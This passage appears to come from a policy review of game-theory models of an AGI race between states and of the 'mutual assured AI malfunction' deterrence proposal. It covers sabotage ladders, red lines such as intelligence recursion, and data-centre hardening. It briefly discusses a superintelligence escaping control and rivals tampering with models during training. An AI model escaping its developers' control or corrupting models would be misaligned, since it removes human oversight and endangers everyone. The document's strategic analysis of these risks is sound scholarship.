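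Tan's contrast between AGI and nuclear weapons depends on what the rival does when a state waits. He assumes that the rival also waits in the nuclear case but deploys in the AGI case, where he explicitly treats its acceleration as the default. If a waiting state instead expects its rival to deploy with probability r, its expected loss from waiting is r(1 − p)D, and the threshold becomes (I + (1 − r)(1 − p)D)/p. The table gives the results for I = 1 and D = 100.

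| Chance that the rival deploys if the state waits (r) | Threshold if p = 0.9 | Threshold if p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 460 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 100 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 10 |

The top row is Tan's nuclear threshold and the bottom row is his threshold for AGI. The disaster drops out of the threshold entirely only if the state is certain that its rival will deploy. With a 10 per cent chance that the rival holds back, the threshold for the riskier system is ten times higher. The chance r corresponds to the chance of an imminent attack in Schelling's threshold, and Tan's racers resemble two nuclear powers that each regard war as inevitable. His conclusion is therefore sound for the last days of a race that neither side thinks it can stop, but it is of little use in judging whether governments could stop one earlier.

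The cancellation also requires the two states' AGIs to be equally risky. If a state believes that its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's, the threshold drops by D times the difference in probability, divided by its own p. With I = 1 and D = 100, a difference of one percentage point is enough to bring the threshold to zero, so the state would deploy even for no prize. Tan calls this the "saviour's trap" and sees it in the way the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have justified competing. Although he does not pursue the reverse case, a state that thinks its rival is the more careful of the two has a reason to let the rival go first, and that reason grows with D.

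Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race, because it would change only the states' estimates of D. The disaster might even speed up the race if each state trusted its own safety work more than its rival's. But it might also persuade each government that the other had become more hesitant, and a small fall in r would raise the threshold considerably.

Tan proposes two remedies. The first would require a state or company to post a large sum and forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. To make the leader as cautious as someone who counted both sides' losses, the sum would have to equal 2D, which Tan admits nobody could pay if the disaster were global ruin. The second is a treaty that gives the loser part of the prize. With I = 1 and D = 100, the loser's share would have to be about 48 per cent if p is 0.9 and almost 50 per cent if p is 0.1. A winner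 with a decisive advantage could stop sharing it, just as a dominant state could break any other promise it had made in advance.

### When each state would choose to pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a much more hopeful result in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely.

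In one game-theory model, a frontrunner and a laggard state compete to build superintelligence. Each can pause, which is assumed to be perfectly safe, or race, which carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if that state wins. The 15 per cent is based on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The surveys did not ask about a race between states, so the figure is a rough guess at the risk that racing would add.

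A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the advantage of winning over losing. A catastrophe does harm C to each state, and C can be greater than 1. A racer's win is safe with probability s, here 0.85. Racing adds 1 − s to a state's capability, and a larger σ means that victory depends less on capability. If the two states start out equally capable and σ is 0.1, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent.

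Let Q be a state's chance of losing if both follow the same policy, and let B = (1 − s)/σ. A state should pause when its rival pauses if

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))Q/(1 − s) − 1,

and it should pause even when its rival races if

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)Q/(1 − s) − 1.

Applied to two states of equal capability, the formulas give these values:

| Case | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|
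| Winner takes all (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Less predictable race (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage from winning (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Racing brings a 5 per cent risk (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 2.9 | 5.2 |

Between the two values, both states racing and both pausing are stable outcomes, and each state pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. Roussel and colleagues call this world "Trust". They call the worlds on either side "Preemption", in which both race, and "Safe Harmony", in which both pause.

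A fourth world, "Subversion", appears when one state is well ahead. For example, if W = 1, σ = 0.1 and the frontrunner has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both states follow the same policy, Subversion occurs when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway and wants to win safely. The laggard races because racing while the frontrunner pauses raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent.

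A government that took a catastrophe to mean human extinction would presumably put C far above 9, and so would pause whatever its rival did. This prediction depends on Roussel and colleagues treating a pause as slower, perfectly safe development, because in their equations one state always wins, even if both pause. A state that pauses while its rival races may still win, and if it does, no catastrophe follows.

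The prediction would change if pausing meant stopping completely. Suppose W is 1, the two states are level and a racing state always beats one that has stopped. Against a racing rival, a state would get 0.425 − 0.15C from racing and −0.15C from stopping, so it would race whatever the value of C, just as in Tan's model. Mutual restraint could still be stable, because neither state would break a moratorium if C was above about 5.7, even if both valued the status quo no more than a safe loss. But however much a government feared catastrophe, it would stop only if it trusted its rival to stop too.

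Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite warnings from leading researchers, a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity, and the safety institutes that several governments have created since November 2023. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Most of this evidence shows public and expert concern rather than what leaders would risk in a contest with a rival.

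### Which predictions survive a change of assumptions

Much of the disagreement depends on whether one state's caution makes both states safer when the other races. Tan, like Abraham and colleagues, assumes that it does not, so a state that is sure its rival will race also races. Roussel and colleagues assume that it does, because in their model only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. They concede that the loser might later build its own superintelligence, and its recklessness would then still endanger everyone. The winner might use its system to stop the loser, but that would require the kind of decisive advantage that Fearon doubts.

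Mutual restraint can be stable in the models of Abraham, Root and Roussel if the shared danger is large enough, and also in Tan's once the rival's deployment is less than certain. That result is fairly robust, but it shows only that an agreement could hold, not that two suspicious governments would reach one. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, similarly distinguishes the decision to build nuclear weapons, which it treats as a prisoner's dilemma, from the decision to use them when both states have a secure second strike, which it treats as a game where peace is stable and both prefer it.

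A comment on the essay describes a case in which both states prefer a race to an agreed pause, because the gain from winning is greater than the loss from coming second and catastrophe is very unlikely. If winning is worth 10 and losing is worth −4, a race with even odds is worth 3 to each state, compared with 0 for pausing. Abraham and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that acceleration always does some harm to both states and that reaching AGI sooner has no value except to the country that gets it first. Governments that expect faster growth or new medicines from AI may not share these assumptions.

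The most robust prediction, shared by the models of Abraham, Tan and Roussel, is that caution becomes more attractive as the gap between the winner's prize and the loser's shrinks. One exception is a state in Tan's saviour's trap, which would race even for half the prize because it does not trust its rival to build AGI safely.

The models of Abraham, Tan and Roussel can represent a partial success that leaves the loser only slightly behind, but they assume the size of the gap is known beforehand, and a wrong guess could change the result. In the example for Abraham's single game, the loser received 20. If it could catch up quickly and receive 70, G would fall from 16 to 6, below the shared cost of 10, and mutual caution would become stable. The models also assume that everyone can recognise AGI when it arrives and can recognise cheating in repeated play. If each round had a 5 per cent chance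 of a false alarm that set off permanent acceleration, cooperation would have about a 64 per cent chance of collapsing within 20 rounds.

Adding allies and third states to the model can make restraint less likely. Suppose a country will hold back only if there is at least a 53 per cent chance that everyone else will too, as in the example with c = 30. It would hold back against one rival that is 80 per cent likely to do so. Three such rivals, deciding independently, would all hold back only about 51 per cent of the time, so the country would accelerate if the other numbers stayed the same. Roussel and colleagues also expect more players to leave less room for a moratorium. Tan argues that extra players would not affect his result, because the shared loss still cancels for each pair.

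Private companies might be the most important omission, because they carry out most of the leading research. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct them. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth, so it may give much less weight than its government does to a disaster that would cost the country trillions of dollars. Roussel and colleagues mention a similar conflict inside government, where a president facing an election within four years may not act in the country's long-term interest. The United States could therefore have good reason to keep to a moratorium while its companies and president had reasons to break it.

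## Would mutual threats of sabotage deter a bid for dominance?

In Root's model of the race, mutual sabotage leaves both states worse off than cooperation would. Hendrycks and colleagues think the power to sabotage could instead keep the peace. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), rivals will sabotage any state that bids for dominance through AI, and a state that expects this will not make the bid.

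Sabotage could also take away what a cheat had gained without the harmful race that serves as punishment in Abraham and colleagues' repeated game.

### What rivals fear and what they might do

A superintelligence could obey the state that built it and let that state dominate all the others, or it could escape control and endanger everybody. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that either outcome would threaten a rival's survival, so the rival has a reason to stop the project even without knowing which will happen.

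The risk of losing control of a superintelligence makes the danger harder to remove by promises. Suppose a government thinks a rival's system has a 30 per cent chance of escaping control, and that it would lose 100 whether the system escaped or the rival used it to dominate. If the rival then makes a believable promise of restraint, the loss from a controlled system might fall to 25. The government's expected loss is still 47.5 (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 25), because the promise does not reduce the risk of an accident. In a September 2025 reply to MAIM's critics in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, both of the Center for AI Safety, expect even the allies of a state building superintelligence to be gravely concerned.

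The possible responses form a ladder:

1. Espionage against the rival's project.
2. Covert sabotage, for example to degrade the training of a model.
3. Open cyberattacks.
4. Physical strikes on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues think are probably unnecessary.
5. Wider hostilities, or threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI, in dire circumstances.

They want governments to explain this ladder to each other in advance, so a state can tell a warning from the start of a war. They also propose agreed inspections and ways to verify where AI chips are.

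Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because sabotage is relatively easy. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, in TIME, makes the more cautious claim that states "may soon" deter each other in this way, and that this will become normal as they recognise the possibility.

States may well be able to sabotage each other's AI projects, but there is less evidence that this threat makes developers hold back, as MAIM requires. Hendrycks and Khoja report that most of the leading AI companies are planning for an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research and development, which could start an intelligence explosion. This is the activity they want the threat of sabotage to deter. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither government yet seems to expect a sudden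 moment of strategic defeat.

### Denial instead of punishment

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) deters by punishment, because an attacker can expect retaliation that outweighs any gain. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) deters mainly by denial, because rivals threaten to wreck the project before it succeeds, which makes the attempt likely to fail.

Under MAIM a state threatens to strike first, against a country that has not attacked it, whereas under MAD it threatens to retaliate and has to do nothing if nobody attacks. A MAIM strike would be preventive, like Israel's raid on Osirak, although Hendrycks and Khoja call it preemption and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

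Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Peace then rested on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM relies on first strikes to keep order. MAIM seems closer to Schelling's idea that leaving cities exposed would keep the peace, but the parallel is limited because destroying a city does not protect the attacker. Destroying an unfinished superintelligence removes a future threat, so a rival has a motive to attack it even while deterrence seems to be working.

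In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM falls short of MAD because retaliation is less reliable and a victim may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these are standards for deterrence by punishment, and that if sabotage makes a project fail, it doesn't matter who was responsible. They also ask less of MAIM than of MAD, since it only has to hold for some years, until states can set up a regime they can verify.

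This answers the objection about retaliation but only half of the objection about attribution. Hendrycks and Khoja also want to use early, mild sabotage to warn the rival that it has crossed a line. A developer whose training run fails for no visible reason may suspect a fault in its own software, in which case it won't learn that it has crossed a line. To send the warning, the saboteur has to reveal itself, which makes retaliation more likely.

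### Would anyone carry out the threat against a nuclear power?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), appeared within days of the MAIM paper and is the best-known critique of it. Its main point, which Mazarr later restated, is that the threat is not credible. Without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland, and neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war.

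In a December 2025 review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney gives further reasons for China to be cautious. Two nuclear-armed rivals have never fought a major direct war. Americans might mistake a conventional Chinese missile strike on the United States for a nuclear attack, because China apparently has no long-range missiles they would know to be conventional. Washington could increase China's fear by publicly committing to retaliate. Cyberattacks between the two countries are already common, but a physical attack on a rival's civilian AI project would break with precedent.

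Rehman and colleagues also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description better fits the pursuit of total dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect governments to accept this view as they come to understand the stakes, much as governments came to accept MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

The reply is about whether sabotage would be justified, but the threat is credible only if a leader would risk the consequences. MAIM assumes that superintelligence might eventually neutralize a rival's nuclear arsenal. But when the sabotage happens, the victim can still retaliate with its own nuclear weapons. The attacker would have to fear losing its deterrent later more than it fears retaliation now, and a government that shares Fearon's confidence in nuclear weapons would not.

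Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is stronger for the lower rungs of the ladder, because spying and cyberattacks carry less risk and states already do both. The objection therefore still holds for strikes on data centres, except by a government that already believes its survival is at stake. MAIM then depends mostly on covert and digital sabotage, which does less lasting damage.

### How many targets, and how long a delay?

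Hendrycks and Khoja think the most advanced projects are easy to disrupt. These projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are hard to hide underground because they give off so much heat. Security at most companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take a developer a great deal of time and effort, and it would lose ground to its competitors meanwhile.

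The RAND critics counted the sites that make up a country's AI industry, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja describe a single leading project. Which count matters depends on how the project uses its sites. For example, a saboteur might have an independent 90 per cent chance of disabling each of a project's five data centres. If the project needs all five, the saboteur is almost certain to stop it. If any one could finish the work, the saboteur has to disable all five, and has only about a 59 per cent chance of doing so.

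The amount of computing the dangerous step requires also matters. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, list this as an unanswered question. If a state needs a very large training run, rivals might see it coming and disrupt it. If a small amount of further training on an existing model is enough, they may have neither the warning nor the means to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply therefore holds for the near term and for projects that rely on very large training runs, but it weakens if developers learn to do more with less computing or to spread the work.

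The length of the delay also matters. Delaney counts sabotage as effective only if it sets the rival back by at least six months. Barnett and Scher doubt that a state could keep repeating it, because each attack uses up a method and teaches the victim what to defend. If a state had four methods, and each worked once and delayed the rival by six months, it would gain two years and then have no methods left to threaten with.

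Sabotage might work without destroying anything. Delaney suggests that China could tamper with American models during training, or merely claim to have done so. If American commanders doubted the models, they would hesitate to use them for military purposes, and a decisive advantage depends on such uses. But the United States would also have a strong reason to inspect its models and improve its security, so the doubt might not last long.

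### Is holding back any better than being sabotaged?

Rehman and colleagues argued that the threat of sabotage gives a state no reason to halt its AI programme, because the state loses the programme whether it halts or carries on and is sabotaged. David Abecassis, a colleague of Barnett and Scher, similarly argued that sabotage would not harm a determined state enough to deter it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states should tie the threat to especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion. A state that avoided those methods could keep the rest of its programme. To see how much this helps, suppose a state values its ordinary AI programme at 30 and dominance at 100. Suppose also that a bid succeeds unless rivals stop it, and that successful sabotage destroys the whole programme.

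| Chance that sabotage stops the bid | Value of bidding | Best choice if rivals tolerate the ordinary programme | Best choice if rivals demand a complete halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | Bid | Bid |
| 80% | 20 | Hold back | Bid |
| 95% | 5 | Hold back | Bid |

If rivals demand a complete halt, the state has nothing to lose by bidding for dominance, so it will bid however small its chance of success. A narrow demand deters it if sabotage is more than 70 per cent likely to work. The reply therefore meets the objection, provided that rivals leave the state's ordinary programme alone.

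However, the table assumes sabotage severe enough to destroy everything. If rivals only spoil the bid and the state keeps its ordinary programme, a failed bid leaves it no worse off than holding back, so it should bid at every level of risk in the table. Mild sabotage can deter only if bidding itself lowers the state's payoff. If bidding lowers it by 10 whatever the outcome, the state holds back once sabotage is more than about 86 per cent likely to work. That success rate would be hard to achieve with covert operations against a government that expects them. More severe attacks would deter more strongly, but they are hard to carry out against a nuclear-armed state.

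Hendrycks and Khoja also make the weaker claim that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop the bid. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection instead of research. It might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it protects its project heavily and refuses to negotiate, its rivals will know that it is hostile.

The point about cost is sound, but protection is a poor sign of hostility, because a developer also needs it against thieves and terrorists. Some of the RAND critics recommend it as a source of stability. Mazarr would disperse and defend AI infrastructure, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making it more resilient. If a government took this advice, a rival that believed in MAIM could think it was preparing a bid for dominance.

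### Would sabotage stay limited?

The RAND critics' most serious objection is that MAIM would make war more likely. Each side would watch the other's research "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and because neither could tell when the danger had arrived, the result might be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, raises the related concern that states may miss a real advance or sabotage a harmless one.

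Hendrycks and Khoja accept that these dangers exist but attribute them to the race itself. Governments that can't see what their rivals are doing will be tempted to act early whether or not anyone has proposed MAIM. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting the leaders or stealing their models. They think MAIM's escalation ladder, talks and inspections would make preemption more orderly and predictable.

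The temptation to sabotage comes first, but a declared policy of sabotage can change how leaders react to an alarm, because they will have plans ready and may feel they have to act to keep the threat believable.

Suppose twenty ambiguous events occur over five years, such as an unexplained burst of construction at a rival's data centre. If a government without a MAIM policy would attack after 1 per cent of them, the chance of at least one attack is about 18 per cent. If the policy raises that 1 per cent to 5, the chance is about 64 per cent. Inspections might explain many of the events before they caused alarm, but the chance would return to about 18 per cent only if they left about four unexplained. These numbers are invented, but they show that MAIM's effect on stability depends on whether governments adopt openness along with the threats. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend both, but a government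 can make the threats without offering openness or getting its rivals' consent.

The escalation ladder is supposed to limit the damage once sabotage begins. Delaney expects China to start with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate. Barnett and Scher recommend avoiding large jumps in severity, agreeing on ways to de-escalate, keeping emergency channels open, and making clear that any attack would spare population centres. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so the victim might still mistake an attack meant only to slow research for the start of a wider one. He adds that if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, sabotage on American soil would seem less outlandish.

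The response to sabotage also depends on what the saboteur does with its own projects. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own. If China offered to slow down as well, the United States could accept and both countries would survive as great powers. A threat that comes with such an offer is more likely to end in a settlement, although each side would need to check that the other had slowed down.

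### Where is the line?

Critics say there is no obvious threshold at which a state should attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others. Delaney describes how a developer might exploit the lack of a threshold by enlarging its data centres and training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seems worth a crisis.

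Hendrycks and Khoja respond by proposing the intelligence recursion as a red line. They say disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were building the next generation on its own. They also say a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have suggested that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested them. Courts apply words like "reasonable" without a precise definition. Delaney gives the example of Russia, which doesn't know exactly what would lead NATO to shoot down one of its aircraft near NATO countries but is restrained by the possibility.

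In all of these cases, somebody can see that the act has happened, because a power grid has failed, an aircraft has crossed a border, or a court has heard the evidence. But an intelligence recursion takes place inside a company, and AI's share of research could rise from 30 to 90 per cent over two years without obviously crossing the line in any one month. The rival also has to judge alone and in advance, whereas a court would judge afterwards.

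Barnett and Scher argue that states must be able to monitor a red line and must communicate it clearly, and that it must correspond to something they want to prevent. As an example, they suggest a line against training a model that reaches a set level of ability in cyberattacks. Such a line is easier to define than a recursion, but it may also forbid less dangerous systems. MAIM's proponents have not settled whether such a capability would be enough to trigger it. When the host of a Lawfare interview suggested that superhuman skill in cyberattacks or bioweapons alone would do so, Hendrycks answered that it would depend.

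A red line also has to leave rivals time to act. The RAND critics point out that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rivals attack could block the attack. Abecassis warned that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections are for months to years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines if it proved faster.

Barnett and Scher define "breakout time" as the time a country needs to secretly exceed the permitted level of AI. Rivals must detect the attempt and respond before that time runs out. If a breakout takes six months, detection takes four and preparing an operation takes three, the threat fails because rivals are ready a month too late. Hendrycks and Khoja show that exact red lines aren't necessary, but MAIM still needs a line that rivals can observe in time, and their solution relies on inspections that states have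 not yet agreed to.

### What are the odds?

Delaney breaks MAIM into three premises and gives each a rough probability, assuming that the earlier ones hold.

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
- China then takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
- The United States backs down and does not risk a world war (60 per cent).

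Multiplying the figures gives a chance of about 25 per cent. Delaney describes the premises as largely independent, but multiplying the figures doesn't require independence, since each one already assumes the previous premises. A lower third figure would probably reduce the second, because China would be less likely to attack if it expected the Americans to escalate.

His figures also imply, though he does not calculate it, a chance of about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. That covers outcomes ranging from an American project that continues in protected sites to a nuclear war. Even on estimates quite favourable to MAIM, the chance of a dangerous confrontation is therefore two-thirds as high as the 25 per cent chance of success. That 25 per cent includes cases in which the United States gives way only after an attack, so the chance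 that the threat alone is enough must be lower.

Researchers disagree most about the first premise. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either country could gain a decisive lead, since American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence explosion could widen that gap. Putting the first premise at 30 per cent and keeping Delaney's other figures gives about 11 per cent.

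MAIM could be good policy even if it is unlikely to succeed, because the alternative might be worse. Delaney distinguishes predicting that states will behave this way from recommending that they should, and says the recommendation depends on how one compares nuclear war with the dangers of an unrestrained race. Suppose an American race to superintelligence has a 40 per cent chance of ending in loss of control, a slowdown forced by sabotage would halve that chance, and nuclear war would be as bad as losing control. Sabotage is then worth the risk if it has less than a 25 per cent chance of causing nuclear war. If the race has only a 10 per cent chance of ending in loss of control, and a slowdown again halves it, the limit drops to about 5 per cent. Much of the disagreement over MAIM is therefore about how dangerous superintelligence would be, whoever builds it.

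Barnett and Scher, who want an international halt to dangerous AI development, rate the risk of war under mutual sabotage as high and the risk of losing control as moderate. They still prefer its slower pace to some alternatives and regard it as a possible route to an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that suspicious rivals will not accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect cheating and stop it, and that sabotage provides a way to stop it.

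States might make the arrangement steadier by borrowing from earlier treaties. Barnett and Scher cite the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which navies scrapped existing ships. Similar agreements on AI might allow monitoring, or require states to dismantle data centres and chip factories so that a breakout would take longer. As states added such measures, they would depend less on sabotage and more on the agreement.

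If AI systems able to do AI research already exist, a country could quickly break out of an agreement even with little computing power, a problem with no close parallel in naval disarmament. States might then have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones, and Barnett and Scher expect it to be hard to verify that a rival has done so.

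## Should AI projects be easy or hard to destroy?

MAIM works only if rivals can sabotage each other's AI projects. Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller at RAND would prefer American projects to be able to survive an attack. Both sides appeal to the Cold War, when each superpower left its cities open to retaliation and made its missiles hard to destroy. Before a government can apply that lesson to data centres, it has to decide whether they are more like cities or missiles.

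### City or missile?

An exposed missile invites attack because destroying it makes the attacker safer. Destroying a city does not, because the victim can still retaliate.

A data centre that only runs services for banks, hospitals and offices resembles a city as a target. One that is training a system the rival fears also resembles a missile, because destroying it might make the attacker safer in later years. But the victim would keep its submarines and silos, so the attacker would risk the same retaliation as if it had destroyed a city.

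The Soviet Union could tolerate well-protected Polaris missiles because those missiles could not reliably destroy its silos. A rival has no such reassurance about an AGI project, because a successful one might design weapons of any kind.

Nuclear forces and AI projects also differ in how much has to survive an attack. A few surviving submarines are enough for retaliation, but if a training run needs a whole computing cluster, a tenth of the cluster can't finish it in time. Once a model is finished, its owner can copy the file to many places, though it still needs chips to run on. The choice between exposure and protection therefore matters most while a project is unfinished.

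### The case for exposure

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree not to fortify their AI data centres. They cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a precedent, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable to retaliation. They think even a rumour of fortification could alarm a rival.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned nationwide defences but let each side defend its capital and one field of missile silos. The only site the United States built protected silos in North Dakota. The treaty is therefore a precedent for leaving data centres undefended only if they are treated like cities rather than silos.

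Hendrycks and colleagues would also put large data centres in remote places, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack on them would not hit a city. This would save lives in an attack but might also make one more likely. The threshold for preventive attack is C/(sL). Suppose that L is 100 and a strike would remove 80 per cent of the danger, so s is 0.8. If moving the data centre away from a city cuts the attacker's cost, C, from 40 to 24, the threshold falls from 0.50 to 0.30. An advocate of MAIM can accept this, since the lower cost makes the threat easier to believe. A government that mainly wants to avoid being attacked has to weigh the lower threshold against the lower risk that a strike with few deaths would grow into a general war.

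Hendrycks and colleagues' other measures are meant to keep an attack narrow. Inspectors would help a rival distinguish a project that threatens it from a data centre that runs consumer services, so that it could spare the data centre. The group also mentions a joint off-switch that several states could use together to halt a project.

They consider full protection impractical anyway. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, so a developer would have to build deep underground. They estimate that this would take three to five times as long as usual, or four and a half to seven and a half years for a data centre that would ordinarily take 18 months. It would cost several hundred billion dollars, leaving less money for chips. Engineers would have to cool the world's largest computers underground, and they could hardly enlarge the site later if the project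 needed ten times as many chips. The site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

Because fortification is so expensive, a rival may conclude that only a government bidding for dominance would pay for it. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of such a bid. It expects a government making one to bury its data centres 60 per cent of the time, and any other government to do so 5 per cent of the time. If it then sees a bunker under construction, its estimate should rise to about 57 per cent. Better computer security is much weaker evidence of a bid, because nearly every developer wants it. If 95 per cent of bidders and 80 per cent of the others would improve their security, the estimate rises only to about 12 per cent.

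The signal also weakens if ordinary governments bury their data centres for other reasons. If 40 per cent of them would do so to guard against terrorists or a war over something else, seeing a bunker raises the estimate only to about 14 per cent, and a real bid would be harder to spot.

A project that a cautious rival can disrupt is also vulnerable to less cautious governments and to terrorists, a danger that the comparison with cities leaves out. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on chip controls to keep AI out of the hands of rogue actors, but such actors don't need AI chips to damage somebody else's data centre.

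### Riding out an attack, or a lead

Frelinger and Mueller treat AI projects more like missiles. Their AGI Rideout strategy, published in April 2026, is modeled on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI gives its rivals. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it.

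An anonymous blog post, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), describes the measures second-hand, including hardening and dispersing infrastructure, building spare capacity and protecting key staff. A new National Intelligence Center for AI would watch for dangerous military uses of AI abroad. A Strategic AI Response Agency would help produce countermeasures quickly, in coordination with the Pentagon's existing Strategic Capabilities Office.

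According to the same account, Frelinger and Mueller object that a sprint to AGI is a good plan only if the United States gets there first, the benefits come quickly, rivals refrain from attacking, the advantage lasts, and society copes with the disruption. If each of these had an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 33 per cent.

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy extends the idea to a period when a rival may be ahead in AI. A country can try to survive both an attack and such a period, but different things protect it in each case.

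A project needs spare capacity to withstand an attack. Suppose it needs four data centres, and a saboteur has an independent 60 per cent chance of disabling each one. If the developer has only four, the saboteur has a 97 per cent chance of stopping the project. With six, the saboteur must disable at least three, and the chance falls to 82 per cent. With eight, it is about 59 per cent, but the developer has paid for twice as many data centres as it needs. Wohlstetter's dispersed bombers had a similar problem, because an extra base cost more than the missile that could destroy it. The blog post's author also doubts that Rideout is as cheap as Frelinger and Mueller say, and expects it to take money and engineers away from research. Unlike empty bomber bases, spare data centres can at least earn money by running ordinary services until the developer needs them.

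How much a rival's lead in AI matters depends on how long the rival needs to turn better AI into better weapons, and on whether the follower can catch up or build defences first. According to the blog post, Frelinger and Mueller argue that the benefits of AGI may spread gradually and that a fast follower may catch up, though they intend their strategy to work even if neither happens. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, likewise wants resilience and risk management at the core of national AI strategy, because he sees the contest as one of stamina.

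The main objection is that a lead in AI might widen itself by speeding up the leader's research. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and both countries double the capability of their AI every year. The leader's AI is then always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If this speed-up makes the leader's capability double every six months while the follower's still doubles every year, the ratio is about 5.7 after two years and 11 after three. Dispersing and hardening the follower's data centres doesn't change these numbers. The blog post's author argues that surviving the transition might then only delay the follower's irrelevance. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly argues that nuclear weapons only gain time for a state without comparable AI.

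The objection is sound if the gap in AI capability turns into a gap in usable weapons. Even with an AI eleven times as capable on some measure, the leader would still have to find every submarine to disarm a nuclear-armed follower. The follower's ability to ride out a lead therefore depends less on its data centres than on keeping its submarines, launchers and command links able to survive whatever the leader builds. Rideout includes work on countermeasures to protect these forces, which is its best answer to the objection. But it gives no protection to a country without a secure second strike, and little if the leader can build new weapons faster than the follower can adapt.

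The strategy could also frighten the rival it is meant to calm. According to the blog post, China's leaders could interpret hardened American data centres as preparation for a breakout. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about this reaction.

### Promising not to use the advantage

A rival's reasons for attacking also depend on what it expects the leader to do with an advantage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM called Resilient Equilibrium, which combines protection with an effort to change that expectation. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and they would cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind.

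The plan centres on resilience, which includes hiding, dispersing, hardening and defending AI infrastructure, as well as stronger cybersecurity, disaster recovery and training the public to cope when systems fail. Mazarr wants the country to keep enough ability to retaliate that no attacker could expect to get away with an attack made possible by superintelligence.

He admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to work. His plan also combines openness with concealment, which is awkward because a rival that can't find some American data centres may doubt assurances about what is in them. One possible compromise is modelled on the arms agreements of the 1970s, which let each superpower count the other's missile submarines as they were built without knowing where they were at sea. A government might similarly declare how many AI chips it has without revealing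 where some of them are.

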